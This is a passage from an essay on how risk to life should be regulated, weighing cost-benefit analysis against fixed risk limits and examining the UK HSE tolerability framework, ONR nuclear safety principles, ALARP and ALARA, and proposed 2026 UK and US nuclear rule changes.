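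But the neighbours are separate people too, and about ten of them would die. It seems odd to protect the repairman out of respect for individuals when more individuals die as a result. One reply to the critic Steven Kelman in *Defending Cost-Benefit Analysis* (*Regulation*, 1981) makes a similar point. Cleaner air might let one asthmatic stay in a city but eliminate 1,000 jobs, or let 1,000 asthmatics stay but eliminate one job. The writer says these choices differ both economically and morally, which seems clearly right.

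The separateness of people is therefore a good reason to consider more than the total, but it doesn't justify ignoring numbers. The asthma example is a weaker objection to Keating's version than it may first appear, because he objects mainly to adding up small benefits until they outweigh a grave harm. He can let the numbers count when there are lives on both sides.

#### Is serious harm special?

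Keating argues that harms should be treated differently from benefits because most benefits are useful only to people with particular aims. Exceptional visual skill helps an American football quarterback and does little for an accountant, but losing a leg is bad for both. He adds that compensation can make some damage fair after the event. In Vincent v Lake Erie (1910), a shipowner kept a ship tied to someone else's dock during a storm, which saved the ship and damaged the dock. The court made the shipowner pay for the damage, which was fair because money can repair a dock. No payment can restore a dead person, so the terms on which others risk that person's life have to be fair beforehand.

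This is plausible, but some benefits, such as food, heating and medicine, matter as much as safety because they also keep people alive and able to act. Keating accepts this. He defends strict limits on pesticide residues partly because, in a country as rich as the United States, higher crop yields mostly bring more wealth. In a poorer country, whether everyone has enough to eat might depend on those yields, which could justify a looser limit.

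A risk of harm is also different from harm itself. A woman who lives for forty years beside a plant that never explodes keeps all her abilities. She probably takes small risks for small benefits, such as driving across town for better bread. It is hard to see why she could never accept a small risk from the plant in return for a modest benefit. The claim that harm is special is most convincing when the risk is large, or when it falls on so many people that some will almost certainly die.

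#### What would justify a risk to the person who bears it?

Hansson starts from the principle that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, but that other considerations can override this right. He then tries a series of rules for when they do, fixing the faults in each.

Hansson allows risks that people impose on each other in return for the same freedom, as drivers do. He extends this to exchanges of different risks. For example, you may live near a factory whose products you never buy, while using goods from another factory that puts somebody else at risk. He does not accept every risk that brings a greater benefit, because society could then endanger some people for the profit of others. He also does not require the benefit to go to the person at risk, because she could then stop strangers from driving in her city if their journeys did nothing for her.

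Even so, such an exchange could leave a lower class doing all the dangerous jobs and only slightly better off than they would be outside society. So Hansson adds a condition of justice. His final rule allows others to put a person at risk only as part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage.

This rule gives people at risk a much stronger claim than cost-benefit analysis does, but it is not a fixed limit. A country could satisfy the rule by compensating the plant's neighbours well, by spreading hazardous sites across regions, or by capping everyone's risk. A cap protects each person even if the rest of the system turns out less fair than its designers hoped.

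#### Can ordinary benefits ever add up to a life?

Keating borrows an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon to show that they can't. Equipment has fallen on a technician who is helping to broadcast a sports match to tens of millions of people. He is in agony and may die, and his colleagues can free him only by interrupting the broadcast for half an hour. With enough viewers, the total value of an uninterrupted broadcast could exceed any sum assigned to his life, but almost everyone would interrupt it to free him.

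The technician, however, is a known person who is already suffering. Suppose instead that installing the equipment gave each of several technicians a one in a million chance of a fatal fall. Most people would go ahead with the broadcast, although somebody would eventually die if broadcasters did this often enough. Entertainment seems to justify a small enough chance of death. The claim that only comparable benefits count therefore can't hold at every probability, and a supporter of limits has to give the probability at which it begins to apply.

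#### Where does a risk become significant?

Keating agrees that there must be a threshold. People cannot farm, build or travel without endangering others, and they could do nothing worthwhile if no risk were allowed. He says that a "safe" level of risk is one low enough that people can reasonably disregard it. His example is a provision of the Clean Air Act on hazardous pollutants, which requires further EPA action if the person most exposed still has a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million or more.

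He gives four reasons for choosing one in a million. The risk is negligible, and it is much smaller than others that people already face. People may also be unwilling to let an already alarming cancer risk rise by more than this. Finally, it is a round number, and some such number has to be chosen. These are sensible reasons for picking a low figure, but they would support one in 100,000 nearly as well. How strict a one in a million limit is also depends on the period it covers. The Dutch cap allows that risk of death every year, which adds up to about 1 in 14,000 over 70 years, while the American figure is for a whole lifetime.

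Hansson doubts that a theory of rights can produce any such number. He cites the philosopher Robert Nozick, who noted that under traditional theories even stealing a penny violates someone's rights. If no harm is too small to matter under these theories, it is hard to see how they could provide a principled threshold below which a probability is too small to matter. Hansson concludes that the number would have to come from outside the theory.

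The argument from fairness therefore supports having a limit better than it supports any particular one. It also allows an exception, because Keating thinks society may accept a risk above the safe level if keeping the activity going is more important than the extra safety. He says legislators took this view of cotton milling and oil refining, which they thought the economy could not do without. Before requiring compliance "whatever it costs", then, legislators must judge that it will mean sacrificing money, convenience or output, and not something as important as the lives the limit protects. If they are wrong, the argument no longer supports the limit.

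### Objections to fixed limits

#### Worst-case estimates

HSE is partly right that caps lead regulators to rely on unrealistic worst cases, but Hansson's account of how little scientists can observe explains much of the caution. Studies of human populations can reliably detect an increase in a disease only if cases rise by about 10% or more. Common fatal diseases such as lung cancer or heart disease each have a lifetime risk of roughly 10%, so a chemical could kill 1 in every 100 people exposed to it without any study detecting the effect. Most proposed thresholds for a risk too small to worry about are between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, at least a thousand times lower.

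Regulators have to cover this gap, and Hansson suggests a safety factor of about 1,000 for anyone who wants to keep risks below 1 in 100,000. This will sometimes be far too cautious. But a regulator who acted only on observed deaths could miss a risk a thousand times the limit, which is a much worse mistake if the limit is meant to be a guarantee.

The objection is also stronger against some forms of limit than others. It applies strongly to the Dutch cap, which depends on estimated probabilities, but has little bearing on the duty to fence a grinding wheel, because the inspector only has to see that the wheel could injure someone.

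#### Disproportionate cost

*Clean Air*, an article on Whitman in the magazine Resources, argues that society may bear a disproportionate burden if regulators set air standards without considering cost. The seriousness of this problem depends on how strict the limit is. Suppose 50 people live near a plant, each with a yearly risk of death of 2 in a million, and the limit is 1 in a million. Halving the risk would cost £5 million. Over 25 years, this would avert 50 × 1/1,000,000 × 25 = 0.00125 expected deaths. At a value of £2 million for each death prevented, the benefit is £2,500. The owner would have to spend 2,000 times the value of the benefit, and the same money could save many more lives elsewhere.

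Now suppose the cap is 1 in 1,000 and each neighbour's risk is 2 in 1,000. The same £5 million would avert 1.25 deaths, a benefit valued at £2.5 million. The cost is twice the benefit, and the reasonably practicable test would probably require the owner to accept that even without a cap. A high limit seldom forces anyone to buy a grossly disproportionate precaution. It mainly affects cases where an effective precaution doesn't exist or costs an enormous amount.

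Defenders of low limits can reply that the neighbours' claims can't be traded for money. *Pricelessness and Life* (Keating, 2005) discusses the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's view that accident law is committed to the ideal that life is beyond price, but also to putting a price on it in practice. But a neighbour's complaint about an extra one in a million chance of death is weak, and she faces other risks that £5 million could reduce much further. The objection seems to work against very low limits, at least where compliance is expensive, but not against high ones.

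#### Shifting the risk elsewhere

A limit can make people less safe overall. If a plant closes because it can't meet the limit, customers may switch to a supplier with a worse safety record, or to a more dangerous product. Suppose a preservative causes cancer in rats at very high doses but prevents food poisoning that would kill dozens of people a year. Under the Delaney clause, the cancer finding alone would keep it off the market.

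In Whitman, industry argued that very strict air standards could close whole industries and harm workers' health by making them poorer. The Supreme Court said that Congress would have told the EPA to consider such an indirect effect if it had wanted it to. The ruling settled what the statute meant, but it did not show that the effect was unimportant.

The fairness argument justifies ignoring lost profits but not this objection, because the people who would bear the new risk have the same claims as those the limit protects. Legislators could partly solve the problem by telling regulators to count all of a limit's effects on health while still ignoring money. Health effects that come through the economy, such as those of unemployment, would be harder to count, because the estimates are contentious and nearly every industry could claim that closing it would harm someone. A ban written like the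 Delaney clause doesn't let regulators make even the simplest comparison of health effects.

#### A sharp line through a continuum

Under the Dutch cap, a house with a calculated risk of 0.9 in a million may stay and one with a risk of 1.1 in a million may not. The estimates are much less precise than that, so the two houses might be equally safe. Keating admits that one in a million is arbitrary in its exactness, but finds it "sensible in its general order of magnitude". All legal limits are arbitrary in this way, including speed limits and voting ages. But a fixed limit lets a company find out before it builds a plant whether the law will allow it, and prevents the company from wearing the regulator down by arguing about costs.

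A more serious problem is that, if the limit is the only rule, an owner whose risk is already below it need not fit even a cheap valve to reduce the risk further. Keating calls safety-based regulation "strikingly stringent and surprisingly lax" for this reason. The remedy is to keep the limit and add a duty to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

### Limits set by what industry can do

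Regulators base many real limits at least partly on what industry can achieve. The argument so far rests on the assumption that they choose a limit by looking only at the people at risk.

OSHA's limits on toxic substances are fixed limits that depend on what an industry can afford. Once OSHA has set a limit, it binds every firm, and a firm cannot plead that it lacks the money or the technology if OSHA has found that the industry generally will have both. Keating quotes judges who said that a standard could be feasible even if it brought disaster to some marginal firms, and that an employer who had fallen behind the rest of its industry on safety might go out of business. A court even upheld a standard for coke ovens that the most modern ovens in operation met only a third of the time, because it expected the industry to improve.

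OSHA generally regards a standard as affordable if compliance costs less than 1% of the industry's revenue. When it considered limiting hexavalent chromium to 1 microgram per cubic metre of air, it found that compliance would cost electroplaters 2.7% of their revenue, or 65% of their profits. It judged that this cost could change the structure of the industry, and set the limit at 5 micrograms instead.

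Britain's former maximum exposure limits raised the same issue. From 1989 to 2005, regulations used two kinds of limit for hazardous substances in workplace air. Brightmine's *Rethinking the limits* explains that regulators set an "occupational exposure standard" if they could find a level that posed no significant risk to health and was reasonably practicable for industry to meet. If they could find no such level and the substance was seriously harmful, they considered a maximum exposure limit instead. Workers could face some risk even at that limit, and regulators weighed social and economic factors as well as health when they set it. Because the limit applied wherever the substance was used, they had to choose a number that employers could meet even in the jobs where exposure was hardest to control, unless they were willing to end those jobs.

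The maximum exposure limit was legally stricter than the exposure standard, even though cost had played a larger part in setting it. Employers could never exceed the limit, and also had to keep exposure as far below it as was reasonably practicable. An employer who exceeded an exposure standard could still comply with the law by finding out why and fixing the problem as soon as was reasonably practicable.

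HSE's *EH40/2005* (2005) replaced both kinds with a single "workplace exposure limit". Thompsons' *Workplace Exposure Limit*, a law firm's note on the change, says the figures stayed the same. The limits are still fixed in the sense used here. An HSE spokesperson told Hazards, a workplace safety magazine, that any exposure limit "must not be exceeded".

### What is left of "absolute"

The law can apply a limit absolutely even if regulators considered costs when they chose it. For the OSHA limits and the maximum exposure limits, regulators considered costs once, for the whole industry, and individual firms could not reopen the question. Under the reasonably practicable test, by contrast, every firm can argue about costs at its own site.

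A limit of this kind still gives every worker the same maximum exposure, including those with unusually difficult jobs, and an inspector can enforce it by taking an air sample instead of arguing about disproportion. It will also close the worst firms. But it does not tighten by itself when controls get cheaper, so regulators have to keep revising it.

But a limit based on what industry could achieve is not evidence that the risk is tolerable. The fairness argument gives it little support either, except where the activity is important enough to justify the remaining danger. Such a limit is also very unlikely to stop an entire industry, because regulators chose it so that most firms could comply. Like the technology-based criterion, it would permit a very dangerous new technology if no better controls were available. To prevent that, regulators would have to base the limit on how much risk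 people should have to bear, and accept that perhaps no firm could meet it.

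## How the UK framework joins a limit to the reasonably practicable duty

British regulators have used a limit and the reasonably practicable duty together since 1988, when HSE published its tolerability-of-risk framework for nuclear power stations. HSE revised the framework in 1992 after a public inquiry into a proposed station at Hinkley Point, and in 2001 extended it to every hazard covered by the Health and Safety at Work Act.

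In 1992, HSE introduced the framework by describing how it regulated asbestos, lead and radioactive materials. Employers could not let anyone's exposure exceed a fixed level, and they had to reduce exposure below that level as far as was reasonably practicable. The framework applies the same two requirements to risk in general, including the risk of accidents that have never happened.

### Three regions

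HSE draws the framework as a triangle, with low risks at the bottom and high risks at the top, and divides it into three regions.

In the unacceptable region, at the top, HSE would rule out an activity whatever its benefits, unless the operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to keep the activity going. In the tolerable region below it, the operator may carry on if it assesses the risk properly, keeps the risk as low as reasonably practicable, and periodically checks whether it could do more. In the broadly acceptable region, at the bottom, risks are about as small as those that people treat as trivial in daily life, and HSE does not usually ask for further precautions.

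ONR points out that the duty to take reasonably practicable precautions applies in all three regions. The lower boundary therefore only marks the point where inspectors stop pressing an operator for improvements, and the operator must still make any that are reasonably practicable.

The disproportion factor rises with the risk, so an operator whose risk is just below the upper limit still has to do a great deal to reduce it. According to HSE, an operator near the bottom of the tolerable region may not need to spend anything.

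### Where the numbers came from

HSE gives the boundaries as yearly risks of death to an individual:

| Boundary | Workers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Between unacceptable and tolerable | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Between tolerable and broadly acceptable | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |

HSE based its limit for workers on the risks that workers already ran. In 1992, it judged that a risk of death of about 1 in 1,000 a year was the most that any substantial group of British workers ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and some small groups, such as divers, helicopter pilots and demolition workers, faced more. The limit is high, since someone who worked at that level of risk for 40 years would have about a 4% chance of being killed by the job.

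HSE set the limit for the public ten times lower, at 1 in 10,000, which happened to match the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. Michael Barnes, who conducted the Hinkley Point inquiry, had proposed 1 in 100,000. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 as the most that anyone should tolerate from a large plant in any industry, but adopted Barnes's figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations, since they could broadly achieve it. HSE was right to separate the limit from the benchmark, because what a modern design can achieve is a different matter from what a neighbour should have to bear.

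Barnes also proposed a limit of 1 in 5,000 on the average risk to a plant's workers, but HSE did not adopt it as a standard of tolerability. An operator could lower the average by counting contractors or staff who never go near the radiation.

The lower boundary of 1 in a million is roughly the risk of electrocution at home. HSE thought a risk this small does not worry people or change how they behave, provided they get some benefit and somebody takes proper precautions. In 2001, HSE compared this risk with the background risk of dying from any cause, which is about 1 in 100 a year averaged over a lifetime. An extra 1 in a million raises the background risk by one part in 10,000.

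All these figures describe risks people put up with, which doesn't show that they ought to. A miner might have accepted a 1 in 1,000 risk because there was no other work in the village. The traffic comparison is also a weak argument for imposing the same risk on a plant's neighbours, who may benefit much less from the plant than from roads.

HSE based its limit for disasters on a single place, Canvey Island on the Thames, where people lived around several major industrial installations. Parliament discussed the risk, the operators made improvements, and ministers then judged the remaining risk to be just tolerable. On this basis HSE proposed that an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

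An accident that killed exactly 50 people and happened that often would cause one death a century on average. Many ordinary trades kill far more people than that, so the limit can only be justified if losing many people at once is especially bad. HSE warned that the limit might not suit other kinds of disaster, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

HSE is stricter about new development. It advises planners against most new housing near chemical plants if the yearly risk to a hypothetical resident would be above 10 in a million, a tenth of the limit for the public. Refusing permission for new houses costs little, whereas making an existing plant safer can cost a lot. A family could therefore live lawfully at a risk that would lead HSE to object to a new house next door.

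### How often the upper limits matter

HSE calls its numbers "merely guidelines to be interpreted with commonsense", and says that its upper limits on individual risk "rarely bite". One reason is that an activity that put individuals in so much danger would usually raise societal concerns too, and these often influence the decision far more. The other is that the limits were meant for the activities that are hardest to control, and risks in most British industries are well below them. In 1999/2000, the yearly risk of death at work was about 1 in 21,000 in construction and 1 in 15,000 in mining and quarrying.

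These are averages over whole industries, and some jobs are much more dangerous than others. In 1992, HSE thought that roofworkers and miners at the coalface faced risks not far below 1 in 1,000. Some groups may therefore have been closer to the limits than the averages suggest.

HSE does not always follow its numbers at the lower boundary either. In the late 1990s, gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people a year in Great Britain, which is below the broadly acceptable level. HSE still took firm enforcement action. Some of the deaths had happened because landlords avoided paying for simple safety checks, and the victims were often young tenants. The figure was also an average over the whole population, so it was a poor guide to the risk for a tenant with a faulty boiler.

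A limit can be worth having even if it rarely applies, because it applies to the worst cases. But regulators have little experience using this one to stop anything. Most of the pressure on British employers to become safer has probably come from the duty and from good practice.

### Nine pairs of numbers for nuclear sites

ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014), a guide for its inspectors, expresses the three regions as nine pairs of numbers. The higher number in each pair, the Basic Safety Level (BSL), marks the boundary between unacceptable and tolerable. The lower one, the Basic Safety Objective (BSO), marks the boundary between tolerable and broadly acceptable.

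Three of the pairs cover radiation doses in normal operation, one covers faults that designers must plan for, and five cover the risk from accidents. Some examples are below. A millisievert (mSv) is a unit of radiation dose that accounts for harm to the body. The average person in Britain receives 2.6 mSv a year from all sources.

| What ONR looks at | Basic Safety Level | Basic Safety Objective |
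|---|---|---|
| Yearly dose to an employee who works with radiation | 20 mSv | 1 mSv |
| Yearly risk that accidents at the site kill a given person | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| Yearly chance of accidents at one facility that give someone off the site more than 1,000 mSv | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| Yearly chance of accidents that kill 100 or more people | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |

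The third row is the end of a sliding scale. For accidents that give someone off the site a dose between 0.1 and 1 mSv, the BSL is one accident per year. The BSL falls tenfold for each tenfold increase in dose, and the BSO is always a hundred times lower than the BSL.

ONR is much stricter about disasters at nuclear sites than HSE is about disasters at other industrial sites. ONR's BSL for an accident that kills 100 people is 20 times lower than HSE's limit for one that kills 50. The numbers have political as well as technical origins, and ONR traces most of them to arguments at public inquiries and government policy statements about the risks of different activities.

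### A duty in law and a limit in policy

An operator who breaks the reasonably practicable duty commits an offence, but most of the limits are only regulators' policy. ONR's current draft of its revised *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) tells inspectors that the risk framework "has no legal status" and is not in itself a basis for recommending particular actions.

ONR therefore has to apply the limits largely through the duty. If a plant's risk is above a BSL, ONR treats this as a strong sign that the operator has not done everything reasonably practicable, and expects the operator to reject a precaution only if its cost is very highly disproportionate to its benefit. This works well if the operator has missed something, but less well if no reasonably practicable precautions remain, because then there may be no breach of the duty. ONR can still use its licensing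 powers, since nobody may run a nuclear installation without a licence, and it may consider shutting down a plant that stays above a BSL.

This arrangement is weaker than the one HSE started from. The asbestos and lead limits that HSE described in 1992 were binding, and employers had to meet them whatever the cost. When HSE extended the same approach to all kinds of risk, it kept an upper limit but did not make it legally binding.

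Radiation dose limits are the main exception in the nuclear industry, and ONR marks the BSL of 20 mSv a year for employees who work with radiation as a legal limit.

The difference probably exists because an employer can measure a dose. A worker wears a badge that records it, and an inspector can check the reading. Analysts can only estimate the chance of a reactor accident, and two competent teams may well disagree. HSE accepted in 1992 that a fixed standard may have to take account of what people can measure accurately enough to enforce. A court would find it hard to convict an operator for exceeding a risk limit if the operator's experts estimated the risk to be just below the limit and the regulator's experts estimated it to be just above.

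### Dose limits and ALARA

In radiation protection, both the limit and the reasonably practicable duty are law. Britain's Ionising Radiations Regulations 2017 set dose limits and require employers to restrict exposure so far as is reasonably practicable. Radiation specialists usually call the second requirement ALARA, "as low as reasonably achievable". The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) considers ALARA essentially the same as ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", and applies the same test.

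Regulators pair the two because of an assumption about how radiation causes cancer. Under the linear no-threshold model, every dose adds some risk, and the risk is proportional to the dose. HSE used figures in 1992 which imply that each millisievert a worker receives per year adds about a 1 in 20,000 yearly risk of death:

yearly risk ≈ yearly dose in mSv ÷ 20,000

At the legal limit of 20 mSv, this comes to 1 in 1,000, which is also HSE's limit of tolerability for workers. However, radiation mostly causes cancers decades later, which shorten life by less than a fatal fall from a roof at 25. If the model is right, no limit above zero is completely safe, so a worker whose dose is just below the limit still has a strong claim to further protection. If there were a threshold below which radiation did no harm, regulators could set the limit there and would not need ALARA.

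A hypothetical repair job shows what the dose limit and the reasonably practicable duty each contribute. An experienced welder could mend a pipe near a reactor alone and receive 30 mSv. Three less experienced welders would take longer and receive 15 mSv each, or 45 mSv altogether. An employer who only had to keep the total risk down would send the experienced welder, because the expected harm is a third lower. The dose limit forbids this, because it gives each worker a protection that the employer can't remove to lower the total. Hansson thought the manager in the gas leak example owed the repairman the same kind of protection.

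But once the three welders are at 15 mSv each, the limit requires nothing more. A £2,000 shield might cut their doses to 5 mSv each, and only ALARA would require the employer to buy it.

Workers' doses suggest that combining a limit with ALARA has worked. In 1992, HSE reported that the average dose to exposed workers at British nuclear power stations was usually below 2 mSv a year, a tenth of the present limit. ALARA may not fully explain this, since operators have other reasons to keep doses low.

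### Has Britain applied the duty too strictly?

In *Building our nuclear nation* (March 2026), UK ministers largely accepted the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's complaint that the industry applies ALARP disproportionately, and its call for the government to define tolerable risk. They said the tolerability framework was well respected, but that the nuclear sector had come to interpret it too cautiously, without making anyone meaningfully safer.

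Their main example was ONR's BSO for members of the public near nuclear sites, 0.02 mSv a year, which is less than 1% of the average British person's dose. According to the government, the figure leads regulators to impose expensive safety upgrades that have no health benefits.

The figure is less arbitrary than it may seem, because on HSE's numbers a dose of 0.02 mSv a year carries a risk of 1 in a million, which is the boundary of the broadly acceptable region. The government does not propose to revise either the linear model or the framework, and accepting both leads to a figure close to 0.02 mSv. It is also inconsistent to keep the linear model and say that reducing a small dose has no benefit.

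A better argument for the government is that the benefit is tiny. Cutting one neighbour's dose from 0.1 to 0.02 mSv would lower her yearly risk of death by about 4 in a million. At £2 million for each death prevented, that is worth £8 a year, or £80 with a disproportion factor of 10. For 1,000 neighbours, the operator should spend up to £80,000 a year. If operators have been spending millions on such reductions, they have gone well beyond what the duty requires. That would justify correcting how people apply the test, which is mostly what the government says it wants, but not weakening the test.

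Ministers also pointed out that if caution delays one plant and Britain burns gas for longer as a result, people may suffer more harm than the caution prevents. At present, when ONR judges whether an operator has reduced its risk enough, it considers only factors within that operator's control. The government plans to let ONR take account of economic growth, climate and national security when it carries out its functions.

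An elected government has a better claim than an inspectorate to speak for the public on what risk is tolerable. But the same government wants many reactors built soon, which gives it a reason to define "tolerable" generously. HSE valued being able to make licensing decisions without interference from government departments or the power industry. It would be sensible for ministers to set the level openly and in general terms, and for the regulator to decide whether a particular plant meets it.

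The UK government promised an independent expert panel that would define the terms of the framework for the nuclear sector and report by June 2026. The panel's remit excludes the legal dose limits. The government also said it would define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, and aimed to settle the change by the end of 2026. That definition could matter more to nuclear operators than the panel's work, because it would determine how much the duty requires of them.

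Regulators and industry have already started to change their practice. In February, ONR welcomed nine agreed principles for applying ALARP and the similar test used in environmental regulation (*Government, regulators and industry unite on new efficient regulatory principles*, 2026). In July, ONR (2026) began consulting on a revision of its safety principles that would keep the BSLs but replace the BSOs with "regulatory focus levels". The new name is meant to make clear that the numbers are a guide to where inspectors should direct their attention, not targets for operators. The level for a person off the site would rise from 0.02 to 0.1 mSv a year.

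On HSE's figures, 0.1 mSv corresponds to a risk of about 1 in 200,000, five times the boundary of the broadly acceptable region. ONR repeats that boundary in the same draft. Its inspectors would therefore stop asking for improvements at a level of risk where HSE still expects operators to make them. The legal duty would still apply there, but in practice nobody would enforce it. This seems a reasonable use of inspectors' time because so little money is at stake, and people at higher risk would keep all their protection.

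None of this is final. When the consultation opened, ONR was still waiting for the panel's findings and intended to use them to update its risk framework. The consultation closed on 18 September, and ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026) gives December 2026 as the expected date for the final version.

### Should the United States keep only the limit?

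The United States is considering a much larger change. In July 2026 its Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed removing the ALARA requirement from its rules while keeping the dose limits. The proposal follows a May 2025 executive order in which President Trump told the NRC to reconsider both ALARA and the linear no-threshold model and to finish revising its rules by November 2026.

The order criticised the linear model for lacking a sound scientific basis and for leading regulators to demand protection against doses below natural levels. The criticism has some merit, because population studies miss small effects, so the model's predictions at very low doses are extrapolated from higher ones. If very low doses were harmless, money spent on reducing them would protect nobody. Keeping only the limit would also spare operators from arguing with inspectors about whether one more shield would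 have been reasonable.

The American limits are high. The NRC allows workers 50 mSv a year, two and a half times the British limit. On HSE's figures, that dose carries a yearly risk of 1 in 400, well inside the range HSE regards as unacceptable for any substantial group of workers. Uncertainty about very low doses is a weak reason to leave workers unprotected between, say, 10 and 50 mSv, because these doses are several times natural background and a worker might receive them every year.

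Supporters of the change could reply that few workers would get near 50 mSv, because employers fear lawsuits and a worker who reaches the limit can't do any more radiation work that year. These incentives are real, but they are weakest for a small contractor with temporary staff, who may have left long before any cancer appears.

The NRC could meet the complaint about trivial doses without abolishing the duty, by setting a floor below which nobody has to reduce doses further. Britain's regulatory focus levels would do nearly the same thing. Alternatively, the NRC could drop ALARA and lower the limits to compensate. But a limit has to hold for every job, including the occasional repair that nobody can do without a high dose. If the NRC set the limit at 5 mSv, some of those repairs would become impossible or would need many workers taking turns. If it dropped ALARA and left the limit at 50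 mSv, employers would have no legal reason to keep doses low in the thousands of ordinary jobs where they easily could. ALARA lets a regulator allow high doses in the hardest jobs without allowing them in all the others.

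## When the lowest practicable risk is still intolerable

Sometimes a plant's owner has taken every reasonably practicable precaution and the risk is still above the limit of tolerability. Exceeding the limit is then a strong reason to close the plant, even though the owner has met the reasonably practicable duty and so has no reason under that duty to close it.

Because ONR judges whether an owner has met the duty separately from whether the risk is tolerable, a plant can be in any of four positions:

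| | Risk above the limit | Risk below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Owner has taken every reasonably practicable measure | The owner has met the duty, but should stop unless there is an exceptional reason to continue | The plant may run, and the owner must keep looking for improvements |
| Owner has left out a reasonably practicable measure | The owner is in breach and should act urgently | The owner is in breach, but inspectors may have more pressing work |

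An owner may keep operating if the risk is below the limit and it has taken every reasonably practicable precaution, but it will be in breach if it ignores a cheap and effective safety device that comes on the market later.

An owner who keeps risk below the limit but leaves out a reasonable measure is breaking the law, although ONR may still let the activity go ahead. Under its 2024 framework, inspectors consider the size of the shortfall and whether refusing permission would be disproportionate. They can respond more severely if the owner has a history of avoiding legal requirements for profit, but they can't be more lenient because of a good record.

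If the risk is above the limit and the owner has left out a practicable measure, the owner must act under both the duty and the limit. Adding the measure will often bring the risk below the limit. If it doesn't, the owner has done everything practicable and the risk is still unacceptable.

ONR's 2024 framework is not entirely consistent about what should happen when a risk is ALARP but still intolerable. In its general account of how it makes decisions, ONR says that once a risk is found to be ALARP, the next step is a decision such as granting permission. But in its flow chart for unacceptable risks, inspectors check for exceptional circumstances, a long-term strategy and any remaining short-term options. The flow chart has to take priority, because otherwise the limit would make no difference to an owner who had met the duty.

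### A plant with nothing reasonable left to do

Suppose a plant that processes nuclear fuel exposes each of ten neighbours to a 5 in 10,000 chance of death every year. Neither the plant nor the neighbours can move. The owner's engineers have found only one further measure, a containment system that costs £50 million and would cut each neighbour's risk to 4 in 10,000 for 20 years. At a VPF of £2 million and a disproportion factor of 10, and ignoring discounting:

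- deaths averted = 10 × 1/10,000 × 20 = 0.02
- benefit = 0.02 × £2 million = £40,000
- the most the owner must spend = 10 × £40,000 = £400,000

The system costs 125 times that, so the owner has met the duty without buying it. Yet the risk is five times the limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public. Over 20 years, each neighbour has about a 1% chance of being killed by the plant.

The duty requires so little here partly because there are so few neighbours. If there were 10,000, the system would avert 20 deaths and the owner would have to spend up to £400 million on it, which would be enough to buy it. The duty therefore gives people more protection when many others share their danger, whereas the limit gives each person the same protection however many neighbours they have.

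A higher disproportion factor would not solve the problem. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, guidance for inspectors of hazardous installations, set the factor at 10 or more at the boundary of the unacceptable region. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covered sites with major accident hazards, suggested a very high or even infinite factor above that boundary. HSE has since withdrawn both documents. With an infinite factor, the owner would have to spend the £50 million, and the neighbours would then face a risk of 4 in 10,000, still four times the limit.

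The two withdrawn documents also differ on whether such a plant could be ALARP. *HID's approach* treats the risks as ALARP once neither the inspectors nor the operator can think of any further measure that seems reasonable. Under the COMAH guidance, nobody can demonstrate ALARP in the intolerable region, so an owner could never have met the duty while above the limit.

ONR's reading fits the statute better, because the Act requires reasonably practicable precautions and does not mention tolerability. The COMAH reading is attractive in practice because an intolerable risk would automatically put the owner in breach, but an owner who had already taken every reasonably practicable precaution would then be guilty of failing to take them.

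Under the tolerability framework, the plant should close unless the owner can modify it enough or there is an exceptional reason to keep it open. The containment system isn't enough, but the owner would have a strong incentive to look for other changes. It might still find a different process, or handle so little fuel at a time that an accident could do much less harm.

### What HSE has actually banned

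HSE said in 2001 that it considers banning an activity when it can find no way to make the risk tolerable. The risk may be so high and so hard to control that nobody could be confident in any control measure. Or experts may think the controls are adequate but the public may not, either because people doubt that everyone will follow the controls or because they think nobody should run the risk at all.

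HSE could give few examples. One was 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that is very hard to contain because it readily turns from a solid into a vapour. Regulations banned its manufacture and use in 1967. Another was a group of pottery glazes made with raw lead compounds, which had poisoned many workers. As an example of a ban based on public concern, HSE cited the rule against employing people under 18 in certain jobs with high exposure to lead, such as smelting.

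These bans were probably much easier to impose than closing a plant with no substitute. Potters could switch to safer glazes, which were already accepted practice, and smelters could hire adults. HSE said it kept the bans on 2-naphthylamine and the glazes because controlling the risk would take disproportionate effort when good alternatives existed. HSE therefore had some experience of stopping things that people could easily do without, but its examples show little about how it would treat an activity that society badly wanted and nobody could make safe.

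### When closing a plant doesn't remove the danger

Some exceptions to the limit exist because no available option would meet it. Britain has nuclear facilities left over from its early military and civil programmes, and ONR considers the risk at a number of them already unacceptable or likely to become so without action. Some hold waste in conditions unsuitable for the long term. Closing a waste store would not remove the danger, because it comes from the waste.

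The only lasting solution is to remove the waste, which can increase the risk during the work. Suppose an old waste store exposes each neighbour to a 2 in 10,000 risk of death a year. If the waste stays there for 50 years, that adds up to about 1%. Removing it would take five years at 6 in 10,000 a year, or about 0.3% in total, and the risk would then fall almost to zero. Both options exceed the limit of 1 in 10,000 a year. Removal exceeds it by more during those five years, but cuts each neighbour's total risk by about 70%.

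Waiting is usually worse than this suggests, because as a store decays, the risk rises and there are fewer ways to get the waste out. ONR therefore accepts that a simple engineered solution the operator can install soon may be better than one that would meet modern standards years later. It may even let the work exceed a Basic Safety Level, unless that level is a legal limit, such as the dose limit for workers. Before agreeing, it considers how far the risk would exceed the level, how dangerous the store is now, and how uncertain the estimates are.

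HSE makes similar exceptions for emergency crews, who may face an intolerable risk for a short time to save lives. It also recognises that banning asbestos does not deal with the asbestos already in buildings, which somebody has to remove before demolition.

None of this weakens the case for closing the fuel plant. The owner of the waste store exceeds the limit because every other choice is more dangerous, and it would have the same reason even if the work cost nothing. But the fuel plant's neighbours would be safer if the plant closed and its owner took the fuel away.

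### When ONR lets a working plant carry on

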